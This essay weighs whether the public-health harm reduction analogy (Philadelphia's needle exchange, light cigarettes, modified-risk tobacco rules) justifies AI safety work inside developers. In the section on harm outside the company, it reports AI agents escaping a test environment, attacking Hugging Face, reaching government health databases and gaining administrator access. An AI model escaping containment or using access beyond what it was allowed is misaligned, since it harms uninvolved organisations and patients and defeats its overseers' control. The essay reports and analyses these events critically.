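# Where the public health harm reduction analogy breaks down for AI developers

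## What is harm reduction, and how is it used to justify AI safety work?

Harm reduction is a public health approach that accepts that a harmful behaviour may continue and aims to lower the total harm it causes. Its best-known form is the needle exchange, where people who inject drugs can get sterile syringes without first promising to stop. Marlatt (1996), in *Harm Reduction*, traces Amsterdam's first exchange, in 1984, to lobbying by a drug users' union. The movement grew alongside an American drug policy aimed at what *The Psychology of Harm Reduction* (1997) calls "prevalence reduction", or getting fewer people to use drugs at all. Researchers have since applied the same reasoning to alcohol, tobacco, sex education and car safety.

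Some people who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) now defend their work in similar terms. They argue that AI developers, the companies that train the most advanced models and decide whether and how to release them, will continue regardless of what anyone else thinks, so someone may as well make the models less dangerous. One version of this defence relies on the example of a particular needle exchange in Philadelphia, and the details of that case affect how well the comparison works.

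### Prevention Point

More than 500 people died of AIDS in Philadelphia in 1991, and shared syringes were one of the main ways HIV spread through the city. That year, members of the local chapter of ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, started a project called Prevention Point to give away clean syringes in Kensington, a neighbourhood with one of the largest open-air drug markets on the East Coast. Volunteers worked from card tables on the sidewalk and from the backs of cars. Jose DeMarco, who helped to set it up, told PhillyVoice for *32 years ago, Philly began using syringe exchanges to fight AIDS* (2024) that active drug users ran the exchange and that neighbours sometimes overturned the tables. The packs it gives out have since grown. A worker who showed one to PIX11 for *Nonprofit fighting opioid epidemic in neighborhood where drugs are openly sold, used* listed cookers, ties,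 cottons, sterile water, antibiotic ointment and wipes, all meant to reduce the risk of infection from injecting.

The exchange was illegal because Pennsylvania treated syringes for illegal drugs as drug paraphernalia and made it a crime to distribute them. Scott Burris, the lawyer who negotiated the first contract between the city and Prevention Point, argued that legislators had aimed the law at people who sold such equipment for profit, and that the city had a general power to protect public health. Mayor Ed Rendell declared a public health emergency and, on July 27, 1992, signed an executive order authorising the exchange. The state health commissioner threatened to arrest the people running it. Rendell replied that the police could arrest him first, and no arrests followed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘An argument that made no sense at all’* (2018).

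The mayor's order did not change state law. In February 2024, Pennsylvania still treated syringes used with illegal drugs as paraphernalia, and Philadelphia and Pittsburgh relied on special public health powers, according to The Bradford Era's *Pa. bill offering clean needles, hope for those with addiction advances* (2024). Political support has also weakened. Mayor Cherelle Parker's administration withdrew nearly $1 million from the syringe program, which now runs without public money. The program gave out 8.8 million syringes in 2022 and 1.7 million in fiscal year 2025–26, according to PhillyVoice's *Prevention Point's syringe exchange services have contracted since Philly cut $1 million* (2026).

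Supporters of Philadelphia's needle exchange often cite an estimate that it averted 10,592 HIV diagnoses in ten years. *Using Interrupted Time Series Analysis* (Ruiz, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2019) used the city's records to forecast how many diagnoses there would have been among people who inject drugs between 1993 and 2002 if the policy had not changed. The forecast, made with a standard method that projects a series forward from its own past behaviour, was 15,248. The city reported 4,656, as The Philadelphia Inquirer noted in *Philly’s needle exchange prevented 10,000 HIV diagnoses*, and the estimate of 10,592 is the difference.

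The estimate depends on a forecast that assumes the pattern of the years before legalisation would have held for another decade. Epidemics often slow on their own once many of the people at highest risk have caught the virus. Diagnoses also trail infections, sometimes by years, so part of the early fall may reflect changes from before the exchange opened legally. To check whether general HIV campaigns could explain the fall, Ruiz and colleagues also tracked diagnoses among men who have sex with men and do not inject drugs, as WHYY reported in *Syringe exchange saved billions in HIV-related costs in Philadelphia, study finds*. Such campaigns would have reached both groups, while clean syringes would have helped only people who inject. The comparison cannot rule out other changes specific to drug users, and the city's own health officials gave part of the credit to drug treatment and to new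 habits among long-time users. Prevention Point's director was also a co-author of the study.

The same method estimated a smaller effect in Baltimore. It forecast 7,263 diagnoses there, against 5,372 observed, according to the abstract in the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Policy Change and Implementation of a Needle Exchange Program*. That is a reduction of 26 percent, compared with 69 percent in Philadelphia. Ruiz and colleagues suspected that Baltimore's stricter rules had limited its program. In a passage that Drug Policy Facts reprints, they note that for some years clients there had to hand in two syringes from outside the program to get one clean one. Many other studies have found that exchanges reduce HIV, so there is little doubt that Philadelphia's program did too, though the exact size of the reduction is uncertain.

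### A definition and an identity

The Institute of Medicine's *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001), a chapter in an American study of tobacco, defines a harm reduction policy as one that explicitly assumes the unwanted behaviour may continue and aims to lower the total adverse consequences, including those of the continued behaviour.

The Institute of Medicine wrote of the behaviour's continuation "as a possibility", which is much weaker than predicting that nothing can stop it. A city can hand out syringes and pay for drug treatment at the same time, and Marlatt describes abstinence as the ideal outcome of harm reduction, with anything that moves a person towards less harm counting as progress. A harm reduction policy aims to reduce harm but may fail to do so. The Institute of Medicine warned that one usually cannot work out in advance, from theory, whether a given measure will reduce harm.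 It even allowed that a campaign for pure abstinence might reduce total harm the most.

Total harm also includes harm to people who don't use drugs. The Institute of Medicine counted illness and death among users and nonusers, crime, the cost of enforcement to taxpayers and the intrusiveness of the state. Some writers use "harm reduction" more narrowly, for measures that protect people who continue to use drugs. The wider sense is the right one for judging a whole policy, because a measure can help each user and still increase total harm.

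To see how that could happen it helps to split total harm into parts. The Institute of Medicine takes its formula from the drug policy researchers Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter:

Total harm = harmfulness (per use) × intensity (per user) × prevalence (of use)

Harmfulness is the average damage from one act, intensity is how often each person does it, and prevalence is how many people do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people each inject drugs 500 times a year, and that one injection in 10,000 leads to an HIV infection. Total harm is then 1,000 × 500 ÷ 10,000, or 50 infections a year. If clean syringes halve the risk per injection and nothing else changes, the total falls to 25. But suppose the lower risk also draws in another 100 people and everyone injects 600 times a year. That makes 660,000 injections at half the old risk, or 33 infections, which is still well below 50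 but loses about a third of the expected benefit. The number of injections would have to double to cancel the benefit entirely.

Total harm can fall or rise through any of the three factors. A needle exchange can therefore reduce harm without persuading anyone to stop using drugs, but harm can also rise for reasons unrelated to the exchange. In Philadelphia, the opioid fentanyl largely replaced heroin. Fentanyl wears off faster, so people who had injected a few times a day began injecting every few hours. This made them more likely to share or reuse syringes, so both intensity and harmfulness increased. New HIV diagnoses among people who inject drugs rose from 33 in 2016 to 71 in 2018, even though the city's needle exchange, Prevention Point, was open throughout.

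The Institute of Medicine cautioned that the three factors may not be independent. If a drug seems less dangerous, more people may start using it, fewer may quit, and some who had quit may return. This is called risk compensation, where people use something more, or more dangerously, because it has become safer. How much this happens is an empirical question, and the answer varies by behaviour.

### From syringes to AI

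Safety work is research or engineering meant to lower the chance or size of harm from an AI system. Deployment is putting a system to use, whether inside the company that built it or with customers. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, an essay from January 2025, uses "AI safety" more narrowly, to mean technical ways of preventing large-scale harm from deployment. But harm can begin earlier, while a developer is still training or testing a model.

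Capability means what tasks a system can do, and how hard or long those tasks can be. Reliability means how consistently it does what someone asked, without errors or unauthorised actions. A coding assistant that can rewrite a whole program is more capable than one that can only correct a line, but it is unreliable if it also deletes files that nobody told it to touch.

*AI Security is Harm Reduction*, a short LessWrong post from 2026, probably the summer, gives the fullest statement of the harm reduction defence. It is listed among the posts of Quinn, who writes the newsletter *AI security via formal methods*. Quinn disapproves of AI development but works on it, which puzzles some friends and relatives, and at times Quinn too. The post answers by comparing the work to Prevention Point's. Quinn expects developers to pursue recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems,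 with or without outside approval. Quinn does not condone this, but argues that "if its going to happen anyway it might as well be secure."

Quinn's post gets the history slightly wrong. Quinn writes that the Drug Enforcement Administration went after Prevention Point and that many arrests followed. The newspaper accounts describe threats from state and federal officials, but no arrests after the mayor's order. They don't make clear whether police arrested anyone in 1991, when the program ran underground and volunteers risked arrest. The moral point still holds. The activists believed that people in Kensington would inject either way and that a clean syringe was better than a dirty one, and they were willing to break the law to act on that belief.

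Formal methods, the subject of Quinn's newsletter, are one candidate for AI safety's equivalent of the clean syringe. They are techniques for proving mathematically that software meets a written specification. A commenter under the post suggested that an advanced AI system might rewrite parts of itself as ordinary symbolic code, because such code runs faster than a neural network imitating the same procedure. Proofs could then guarantee certain properties of those parts, and might also keep the system from escaping its confines and make its workings easier to read. The remaining problem would be outer alignment, which means specifying the right goal. The commenter offered no experiment to support this conjecture about future systems, so the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for sterile syringes.

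"Security" is also ambiguous here. *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, another LessWrong post, distinguishes protecting the organisation that builds a system, for instance against a foreign state stealing the model, from preventing harm that arises because the system itself is insecure. The commenter's hope of preventing escape concerns the system itself, but a lot of work also called security protects the company's property, which benefits the owner first.

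### The argument in five premises

Put as strongly as possible, the case for safety work as harm reduction rests on five premises. Each faces its own test.

1. The activity will continue. Thousands of people in Kensington had an addiction, and no volunteer could expect them all to quit. Quinn makes the same forecast about a handful of companies. The test is whether a developer's conduct is as fixed as the argument assumes.

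2. The help lowers the harm per use. A sterile syringe carries no virus, so the mechanism is plain. An AI developer sells the thing it claims to have made safer, as cigarette companies did, which raises the question of what happens when the seller makes the product safer.

3. The help does not enlarge the activity. Rendell thought it common sense that "no one will become an addict because someone gives them a clean needle". With AI there are several ways for the premise to fail, and so several questions to ask: how a gain in reliability becomes a gain in capability, whether making a system safer leads to more dangerous use, and what changes when several developers compete. Quinn has noticed a smaller leak. A friend who gives career advice once heard a client, one out of hundreds, call safety the easiest way into an AI job.

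4. The helper cannot stop it. A volunteer who stayed at home would not have cured anyone's addiction. A reader who replied to Quinn doubted that the same is true of AI, and asked whether developers would press on with self-improvement if nobody were around to secure it. Perhaps they commit to the dangerous part because they count on others to clean up. This premise, too, depends on how fixed a developer's conduct really is, and one engineer's refusal may matter far less than the refusal of all of them.

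5. Those helped are those at risk. The person who took a syringe from the card table was the person most likely to catch HIV from a dirty one. When an engineer secures a developer's system, the developer receives the help, while much of the danger falls on third parties, people who neither chose the activity nor take part in it. Hence the question of who is helped, who decides, and who bears the harm.

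Given MacCoun and Reuter's identity, the first four premises imply that helping reduces total harm. If the activity continues whether or not anyone helps, withholding help does not reduce its prevalence or intensity. If help does not enlarge the activity, offering it does not increase them either. Help therefore lowers harmfulness without raising the other two factors, and refusing it leaves more people hurt in order to keep the would-be helper uninvolved. Someone can accept all four premises without approving of the activity, which answers the old complaint that harm reduction condones what it makes safer.

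The identity applies only loosely to AI, though. Prevalence might stand for the number of developers and intensity for how often each one trains or deploys a dangerous system, but average harm per use is not very informative when the fear is of a single catastrophe. The identity also leaves out the fifth premise, so it could show a fall in total harm even if the remaining risk had moved from people who chose it to people who did not.

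## Who is helped, who decides, and who bears the harm?

The fifth premise is that the people helped are also the people at risk. Whether it holds depends on who fills each role. The table compares the two cases.

| Role | Needle exchange | AI safety work |
|---|---|---|
| User | The person who injects, who gets the help, chooses each injection and bears most of the harm | Customers, and the developer itself when it runs models for its own research |
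| Supplier | Drug dealers, who get no help | The developer, which gets most of the help, decides on release and earns from it |
| Helper | Volunteers and health workers, who earn nothing from drug sales | Safety workers, many of them on the developer's payroll |
| Third parties | Partners, children, neighbours, victims of crime, taxpayers | Organisations whose systems an AI agent breaks into, people whose records they hold, the wider public |
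| Whoever can stop the activity | The user, with difficulty; the police have tried | The developer's leadership; courts and governments to some extent |

The largest difference is in the supplier's row. Safety workers at an AI developer work for the supplier, whereas nobody at Prevention Point worked for the dealers in Kensington. A closer comparison would be a chemist whom a dealer hires to test each batch for poison. Fewer buyers would die, which is a good reason to do the job. But the dealer would also have a better product to sell, would still decide what to sell, and would pay the chemist's wages. A safety worker who urges an employer to stop may lose a job, a risk that a volunteer doesn't face when urging a drug user to quit.

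Some AI work resembles a needle exchange. A person who relies on a chatbot for medical advice chooses to do so and bears most of the harm if the advice is wrong, so teaching that person to check the answers would be harm reduction in the ordinary sense. Quinn's defence of safety work, however, concerns developers that use AI to build better AI. Such a developer is both supplier and user. Like a drug user, it chooses the activity and receives the help, but it also expects to profit, and much of the danger falls on other people.

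### The ethics of the needle exchange

Drug users helped found the harm reduction movement, and that history explains much of its ethics. In 1980 hard-drug users in Rotterdam formed the Junkiebond, or Junkie League, which Marlatt describes as a kind of trade union. Its members held that drug users knew their own problems best, and they consulted officials about methadone, free syringes, policing and housing. When Amsterdam's syringe exchange opened, the city's health service delivered syringes in bulk each week, and the league handed them out and collected the used ones. The number of syringes exchanged rose from 100,000 in 1985 to 720,000 in 1988.

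The movement's organisations still emphasise users' rights. The National Harm Reduction Coalition, an American group, calls for respect for the rights of people who use drugs, and activists have borrowed the disability movement's slogan "nothing about us without us". People in the movement have argued about who counts as "us". Marlatt describes a 1995 conference where Heather Edney, who directed the needle exchange in Santa Cruz, California, complained that older men who had given up drugs had dominated the city's first programs and tended to ignore younger users, many of them women. Her own program brought in people who were still using drugs.

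This kind of exchange respects the user's autonomy, meaning the freedom to make decisions about one's own life and body, including bad ones. The user chooses to inject, though addiction makes that choice less than fully free, and takes the clean syringe voluntarily. The help also comes without conditions, whereas most American treatment programs of the time refused people who were still using drugs. Marlatt complained that patients had to abstain before they could get help with abstaining.

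The case for the policy always rested on its consequences as well as on autonomy. Marlatt also quotes Peter Reuter and his colleague Jonathan Caulkins, who wanted governments to accept any program they expected to lower total harm and to reject any that would raise it. This reason can conflict with the appeal to rights. For instance, some harm reduction advocates oppose tobacco taxes as paternalistic, even though there is good evidence that the taxes reduce smoking. Both reasons support providing clean syringes, so an advocate seldom has to say which one the case depends on.

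The reasons for respecting a drug user's choices don't all apply to AI developers. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others, and not for the adult's own good. That principle protects a drug user to the extent that the harm stays with the user, but it offers much less protection to a company whose experiments endanger strangers. Companies and researchers also have freedoms of trade and inquiry, but these don't normally include putting outsiders at risk without asking them.

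The role that drug users played in the harm reduction movement also has no obvious counterpart in AI. An AI version of the Junkiebond, a Dutch drug users' union, would be a union of the people exposed to the danger, with a say in how developers test and release their systems. A developer's safety staff don't fill that role, because they answer to the developer.

### Meeting a company where it is

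Harm reduction workers often speak of "meeting people where they are", which in practice means setting no entry requirements and not scolding. Requirements tend to exclude the people in most danger, and their health suffers as a result. Shame keeps others away, which is why Marlatt wanted services to talk about the harm from drug use and stop calling people addicts.

Neither problem affects an AI developer much, since no stigma prevents a large company from hiring security engineers and it can afford them. A safety researcher who offers to help only if outsiders may inspect the results is asking a powerful organisation to change a business practice, which is very different from asking a sick person to overcome an addiction before seeing a nurse. Marlatt quotes the Harm Reduction Coalition's 1995 rule that one should not take away a person's main way of coping until others are in place. A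 company and its investors may badly want its next training run, but the company does not need the run to cope.

There is still a case for helping a developer without conditions. If the researcher sets a condition and the company refuses, most of those who lose protection are outsiders who had no part in the bargaining. This argument rests on the interests of third parties, though, not on respect for the company's choices. It also depends on whether the developer can get the help elsewhere. If it can't, it may accept the condition, and outsiders would then gain from both the help and the inspection. If a hundred other engineers would do the same work unconditionally, one engineer's condition will achieve very little.

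### Who has the last word on release

A person who injects drugs is deciding about their own body, whereas a handful of people at an AI developer, as company policies specify, decide about systems that can affect many others. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations", and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

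Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined whether each clause of the policy demands, requests, encourages or merely allows an action. In the policy, "Leadership" means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person appoints the advisory group's members and chair, is responsible for funding the work, may reject the group's advice and may decide without hearing it. The board can formally reverse a decision or order a different course, but Coggins and colleagues doubt that this check would hold, partly because the board tried and failed to hold the chief executive to account in 2023.

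The paper's conclusion that the policy guarantees no safety measures at all is too harsh. It counts a clause as a demand only if nobody can work around it, and hardly any voluntary company policy would pass that test. OpenAI does promise not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and to halt development of a model at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI also measures the capability, writes the standard and judges whether its safeguards meet it, so the policy's own wording is enough to support the narrower criticism that OpenAI has the final say.

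OpenAI has since added to these rules without giving anyone outside the company the decision. In May 2026 it published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Under the newer policy, the company decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. It records its reasons, drawing on advice from the Safety Advisory Group and from outside experts "as available and appropriate".

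In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By November it required models and their safeguards to pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before public release. Outside parties test the most capable models, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) mentions no outsider who can veto a release. Employees can propose that the company publicly disclose a safety incident, and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group. So OpenAI also makes the first decision about how much to tell outsiders about the risks they face.

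State officials have some power over OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared the company's restructuring in 2025 after signing a binding agreement with it. One of the terms was a committee to review each model's safety and security, according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The state can enforce the agreement, but the committee is internal to OpenAI. OpenAI has used its authority to pause training and hold models back, whereas volunteers in Kensington never had such power over the dangerous activity.

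### Harm outside the company

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a research environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were running as agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

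California sued OpenAI on November 16. Bonta's office alleges that agents also gained unauthorised access to code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. It says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested the allegations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had also found evidence that its own models breached real-world systems during evaluations.

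The people and organizations affected had not agreed to any of this. Hugging Face did not volunteer as a target. Patients whose records were in a government database had no way to know that a test was under way in another country, and some may never have used an OpenAI product. Bonta's office also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict controls and constant oversight. If that is true, the company had in effect told outsiders that they faced no risk to accept or refuse.

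OpenAI suffered some harm as well. The state alleges that the agents compromised the company's own infrastructure, and TheWrap reports that some gained administrator-level access to critical systems. A developer therefore has its own reasons to want agents that stay contained. Those reasons are weaker than a drug user's reasons to avoid dirty needles, because one dirty needle can kill, while a large company can usually recover from a security breach.

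OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. He also said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. A coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers in August, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that California now accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations.

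The suit rests on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a legal claim about harm to the community at large. Public nuisance fits the case well because the people at risk were mostly not OpenAI's customers and had no contract with it. California seeks financial penalties and court-ordered changes to the company's practices. The changes might protect other outsiders in the future, but they would not help a patient whose records an agent has already reached, and the penalties would punish the company rather than compensate its victims.

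OpenAI's written policies are also aimed mostly at much larger disasters. To count as severe under OpenAI's definition, a harm must kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The policy it wrote to comply with the law has a lower threshold, which includes a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Nothing reported about the Hugging Face attack comes near either figure. OpenAI notes that its other safety measures cover lesser harms, but its rules about when to withhold a model are designed for catastrophes.

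OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have made their own public health comparison. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), they liken AI safeguards to the better roads, seat belts and traffic laws that made driving safer without ending it. They want society to build "AI resilience", meaning organisations and systems that help it withstand and recover from disruption caused by AI. Under this plan, the public would bear part of the risk and do part of the work of reducing it.

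### When help to a supplier protects the public

Harm reduction has always had to consider people who did not choose the risky activity. The Institute of Medicine noted that society may give different weight to the interests of each affected group, and usually gives more to children, who are least able to protect themselves. A needle exchange protects some of these people directly. A user who avoids HIV cannot pass it to a partner, and a used syringe returned to the exchange does not end up in a playground. But not all third parties consented to the exchange either, and some of Prevention Point's neighbours turned over its tables.

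So it can make sense to help one party for the sake of another. An engineer who improves the containment around OpenAI's experiments helps the company, and also protects whichever organisation its agents would have attacked next. It would be odd to refuse the work only because the company benefits.

Some kinds of help to a developer benefit outsiders much more than others. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, separates what a system is supposed to do from what it must not do to others. In her example, a self-driving car is supposed to move into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make other road users brake, speed up or swerve beyond a set limit. Meeting this safety requirement protects everyone else, while the first requirement mainly gives the passenger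 and the manufacturer a better car. Khlaaf complains that AI developers have treated a system as safe when it does what they intended, although the intended use may itself hurt people.

The Hugging Face attack only partly fits her complaint. OpenAI meant to run a contained test, so agents that did what the company intended would have stayed inside the test environment. Work on making them follow instructions would therefore have protected outsiders too. Her complaint applies more strongly to harm from systems that work as planned, such as a capable hacking tool that a developer sells to a careless customer.

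Because the harm falls on different people, a single total can hide a bad trade. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activity causes 40 units of harm a year to people who chose it and 10 units to people who did not. A safety measure cuts the first figure to 10 but raises the second to 20. Total harm falls from 50 to 30, yet third parties are twice as badly off. Now count each unit of third-party harm *w* times, to reflect the view that hurting a bystander is worse than hurting a willing participant. The measure is an improvement only if

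10 + 20*w* < 40 + 10*w*

which is true when *w* is less than 3. Someone who thinks harm to a bystander is more than three times as bad should reject the measure, even though it lowers total harm.

The weight given to third-party harm matters less when third parties bear nearly all the harm, as they would in the AI disasters that safety workers most fear. A measure that cuts third-party harm from 50 units to 25 and leaves the developer's own losses unchanged is an improvement at any positive weight. If the developer has little to lose, a measure that raises third-party harm does more harm than good even at a small weight.

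A safety worker cannot say, as a volunteer in Kensington could, that the work respects the choice of the person at risk, because the developer made the choice and other people face most of the risk. The safety worker can still argue from consequences. Helping a supplier is not harmful in itself, and it may be the quickest way to protect the public. But the safety worker has to show that the help reduces the danger to outsiders, after counting any extra training or release it makes possible.

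## What happens when the seller makes the product safer?

Tobacco and drug companies have both redesigned dangerous products and presented the new versions as safer. Their record is a closer comparison for AI safety work than needle exchange is, because the companies that made the changes also profited from the products, as AI developers do. Cigarette makers lowered the tar that machines measured but not the tar that smokers inhaled. The maker of the painkiller OxyContin produced a tablet that was harder to abuse, but many people who had abused the old one switched to heroin.

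### Light cigarettes

In the early 1950s, researchers showed that smokers had a higher risk of lung cancer and that tobacco tar painted on the backs of mice could cause tumours. Many smokers quit, but most were addicted and either could not quit or did not try. Health officials reasoned that a cigarette with less tar would cause less cancer, which was a reasonable inference at the time. This was harm reduction, though they did not call it that. In 1966 the US Public Health Service concluded that most of the evidence supported the inference, according to *Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy*.

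Manufacturers lowered tar by adding filters, puffing up the tobacco so that each cigarette held less of it, changing the paper, and cutting tiny ventilation holes in the paper around the filter. About 7 percent of cigarettes on the market had these holes at the end of the 1960s, and at least 94 percent had them by 1982, according to CancerNetwork's *Review Suggests FDA Should Tighten Regulations on Filtered Cigarettes*. Over 50 years, the measured tar in American cigarettes fell by more than 60 percent.

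A smoking machine produced those measurements, following a protocol set by the Federal Trade Commission. The machine drew gently and left the holes open, so fresh air diluted the smoke. Smokers easily covered the holes with their lips or fingers, and anyone who drew harder than the machine pulled in more smoke and less air. In a review of the evidence, the National Cancer Institute (2001) concluded that manufacturers had designed cigarettes to produce low readings on the machine and deliver a full dose to the smoker.

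To get their usual nicotine from cigarettes rated lower in nicotine, smokers drew harder, puffed more often, inhaled more deeply or smoked more cigarettes a day. Smoke carries tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, so smokers who got their usual dose of nicotine also got their usual dose of tar. In laboratory studies, smokers compensated a good deal at once, and more as they got used to the new brand. Among smokers in the general population, a cigarette's nicotine rating had little or no relation to blood levels of cotinine, a chemical the body makes from nicotine. The National Cancer Institute concluded that people who switched brands by choice appeared to compensate completely.

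The companies had expected this. When they tried designs that really delivered less nicotine, smokers stopped buying those brands. Internal documents also describe more promising options, including filters that could remove particular poisons, and catalysts such as palladium that reduced the carcinogens in smoke. But no company turned this work into a product proven to be less harmful. The main selling point of such a cigarette would have been its lower toxicity, which the companies could not advertise while denying that smoking caused disease at all.

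AI developers differ here because several of them openly describe their own products as dangerous, so they can advertise real safety improvements without contradicting themselves. They still share the other incentive, to prefer safety measures that customers don't notice over measures that make the product less appealing.

The marketing did separate damage. Companies put "Light" and "Ultra-Light" in brand names and aimed them at smokers who were thinking of quitting. Many of those smokers switched, believing they had lowered their risk or taken a step towards stopping. Official figures may have helped persuade them. Australian health authorities published machine-measured tar levels from 1967, and packets carried the numbers until 2006, according to *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*. Some Australian smokers still believe their preferred brand is less harmful.

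The new designs' effect on disease is harder to determine because two kinds of evidence conflict. Studies comparing groups of smokers repeatedly found less lung cancer among those who smoked filtered or low-tar brands. *Systematic review with meta-analysis of the epidemiological evidence in the 1900s*, which pools many of these studies, estimates that people who smoked only filtered cigarettes had 0.69 times the lung cancer risk of people who smoked only plain ones (95 percent confidence interval 0.61 to 0.78). But smokers' risk of lung cancer rose between two large American Cancer Society studies begun more than 20 years apart, while measured tar fell steeply. The increase remained after researchers adjusted for how many cigarettes people smoked and for how long.

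The National Cancer Institute gave more weight to the second kind of evidence. People who choose light cigarettes tend to worry more about their health and may later quit or cut down, which would make their brand look safer than it is. Adjusting for cigarettes per day can also mislead if switching brands causes people to smoke more. The pooled analysis disputes part of this argument and adjusts for other aspects of smoking where possible.

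The evidence on adenocarcinoma, a lung cancer that forms in gland cells, is less favourable to filters. The pooled analysis found no statistically significant reduction in it. Song and colleagues, in *Cigarette Filter Ventilation and its Relationship to Increasing Rates of Lung Adenocarcinoma*, reviewed 3,284 publications along with internal company documents and concluded that ventilation had probably contributed to the rise of this cancer. Deeper puffs may carry smoke to cells more prone to it. Song and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in the case, which is that studies of chemical markers in smokers' bodies show no reduction in exposure, but those markers do not measure what reaches the lung.

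Filters may therefore have prevented some cancers and contributed to others. Even on the most favourable estimate, a smoker who would otherwise have quit but switched to a light brand ended up worse off. Comparing smokers of different brands cannot detect that harm, because the comparison does not include people who quit.

### The modified-risk test

The Institute of Medicine argued, with light cigarettes in mind, that wrongly accepting a product as safer is a worse mistake than wrongly rejecting one that is safer. Its main reason was that the first mistake is hard to undo. A product that draws in new users may leave many of them addicted, and it can take decades to learn how a tobacco product affects health. The institute recommended that governments demand stronger proof, move one step at a time and watch the results closely. It also noted that tobacco companies' past conduct had led many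 people to distrust any manufacturer's safety assessment.

If regulators keep a safer product off the market, or forbid its maker to explain why it is safer, some smokers who would have switched will keep smoking and die. The Institute of Medicine accepted that in most other fields, including car safety, changes in behaviour had reduced the benefit of safety measures but not eliminated it. Its argument for a higher standard is strongest when a product is addictive, its harm appears slowly and its maker has misled people before.

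Congress adopted much of this approach in 2009. The U.S. Code's *Modified risk tobacco products* bars a company from marketing a tobacco product as less harmful, or calling it "light", "mild" or "low", without a government order. To get one, the company must demonstrate that the product, "as it is actually used by consumers", will significantly reduce harm to individual tobacco users and benefit the health of the whole population, including people who don't use tobacco. The company must also keep studying the product once it is on sale.

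The law lists what officials have to consider, and a simple inequality shows how the main items fit together. Let *r* be the harm from the new product as a fraction of the harm from smoking. Let *S* be the number of smokers who switch completely and would otherwise have kept smoking, *Q* the number who switch but would otherwise have quit, and *N* the number of new users who would otherwise have used nothing. Each person in the first group avoids 1 − *r* units of harm, and each person in the other two takes on *r* units. Total harm falls only if

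*S*(1 − *r*) > (*Q* + *N*)*r*

If the new product is 5 percent as harmful as smoking, one smoker who switches to it offsets the harm to 19 users who would otherwise have used nothing. At 50 percent, one switcher offsets the harm to only one such user. For light cigarettes with complete compensation, *r* is about 1, so the left side of the inequality is about zero, and every smoker whom the label kept from quitting added to the total harm. The inequality leaves out people who use both products and new users who later take up smoking, so the real calculation is harder.

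The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which applies the test, has granted few modified risk orders. FDA's *Modified Risk Granted Orders* lists orders for General snus, a Swedish-style oral tobacco, in 2019 and for the IQOS heated tobacco system in 2020. The FDA renewed the snus orders in November 2024 and the IQOS orders in April 2026. It also approved claims for two VLN cigarettes in 2021 and Copenhagen snuff in 2023.

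The most disputed decision came on June 30, 2026, when the FDA (2026) allowed Swedish Match, a Philip Morris International subsidiary, to advertise 20 ZYN nicotine pouch products with the claim that using them instead of cigarettes lowers the risk of six diseases, including lung cancer and heart disease. The pouches go between the lip and gum and contain nicotine but no tobacco leaf. The permission lasts five years, but the FDA may withdraw it sooner if, for example, many more young people start using the pouches.

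The case that ZYN is less harmful than smoking is strong. Most of the 42 harmful or potentially harmful chemicals that the company reported were at levels too low to quantify, according to FDA's *Technical Project Lead (TPL) Review of MRTPAs* (2026). In a company study, people who used its pouches had chemical markers in their bodies similar to those of people who used no tobacco. Long-term evidence on the pouches themselves is limited. The FDA relied on decades of data about Swedish snus and accepted the company's argument that the two products are similar enough for a valid comparison. The American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network, or ACS CAN (2026), had objected to this before the decision, arguing that the law requires a separate analysis of each product.

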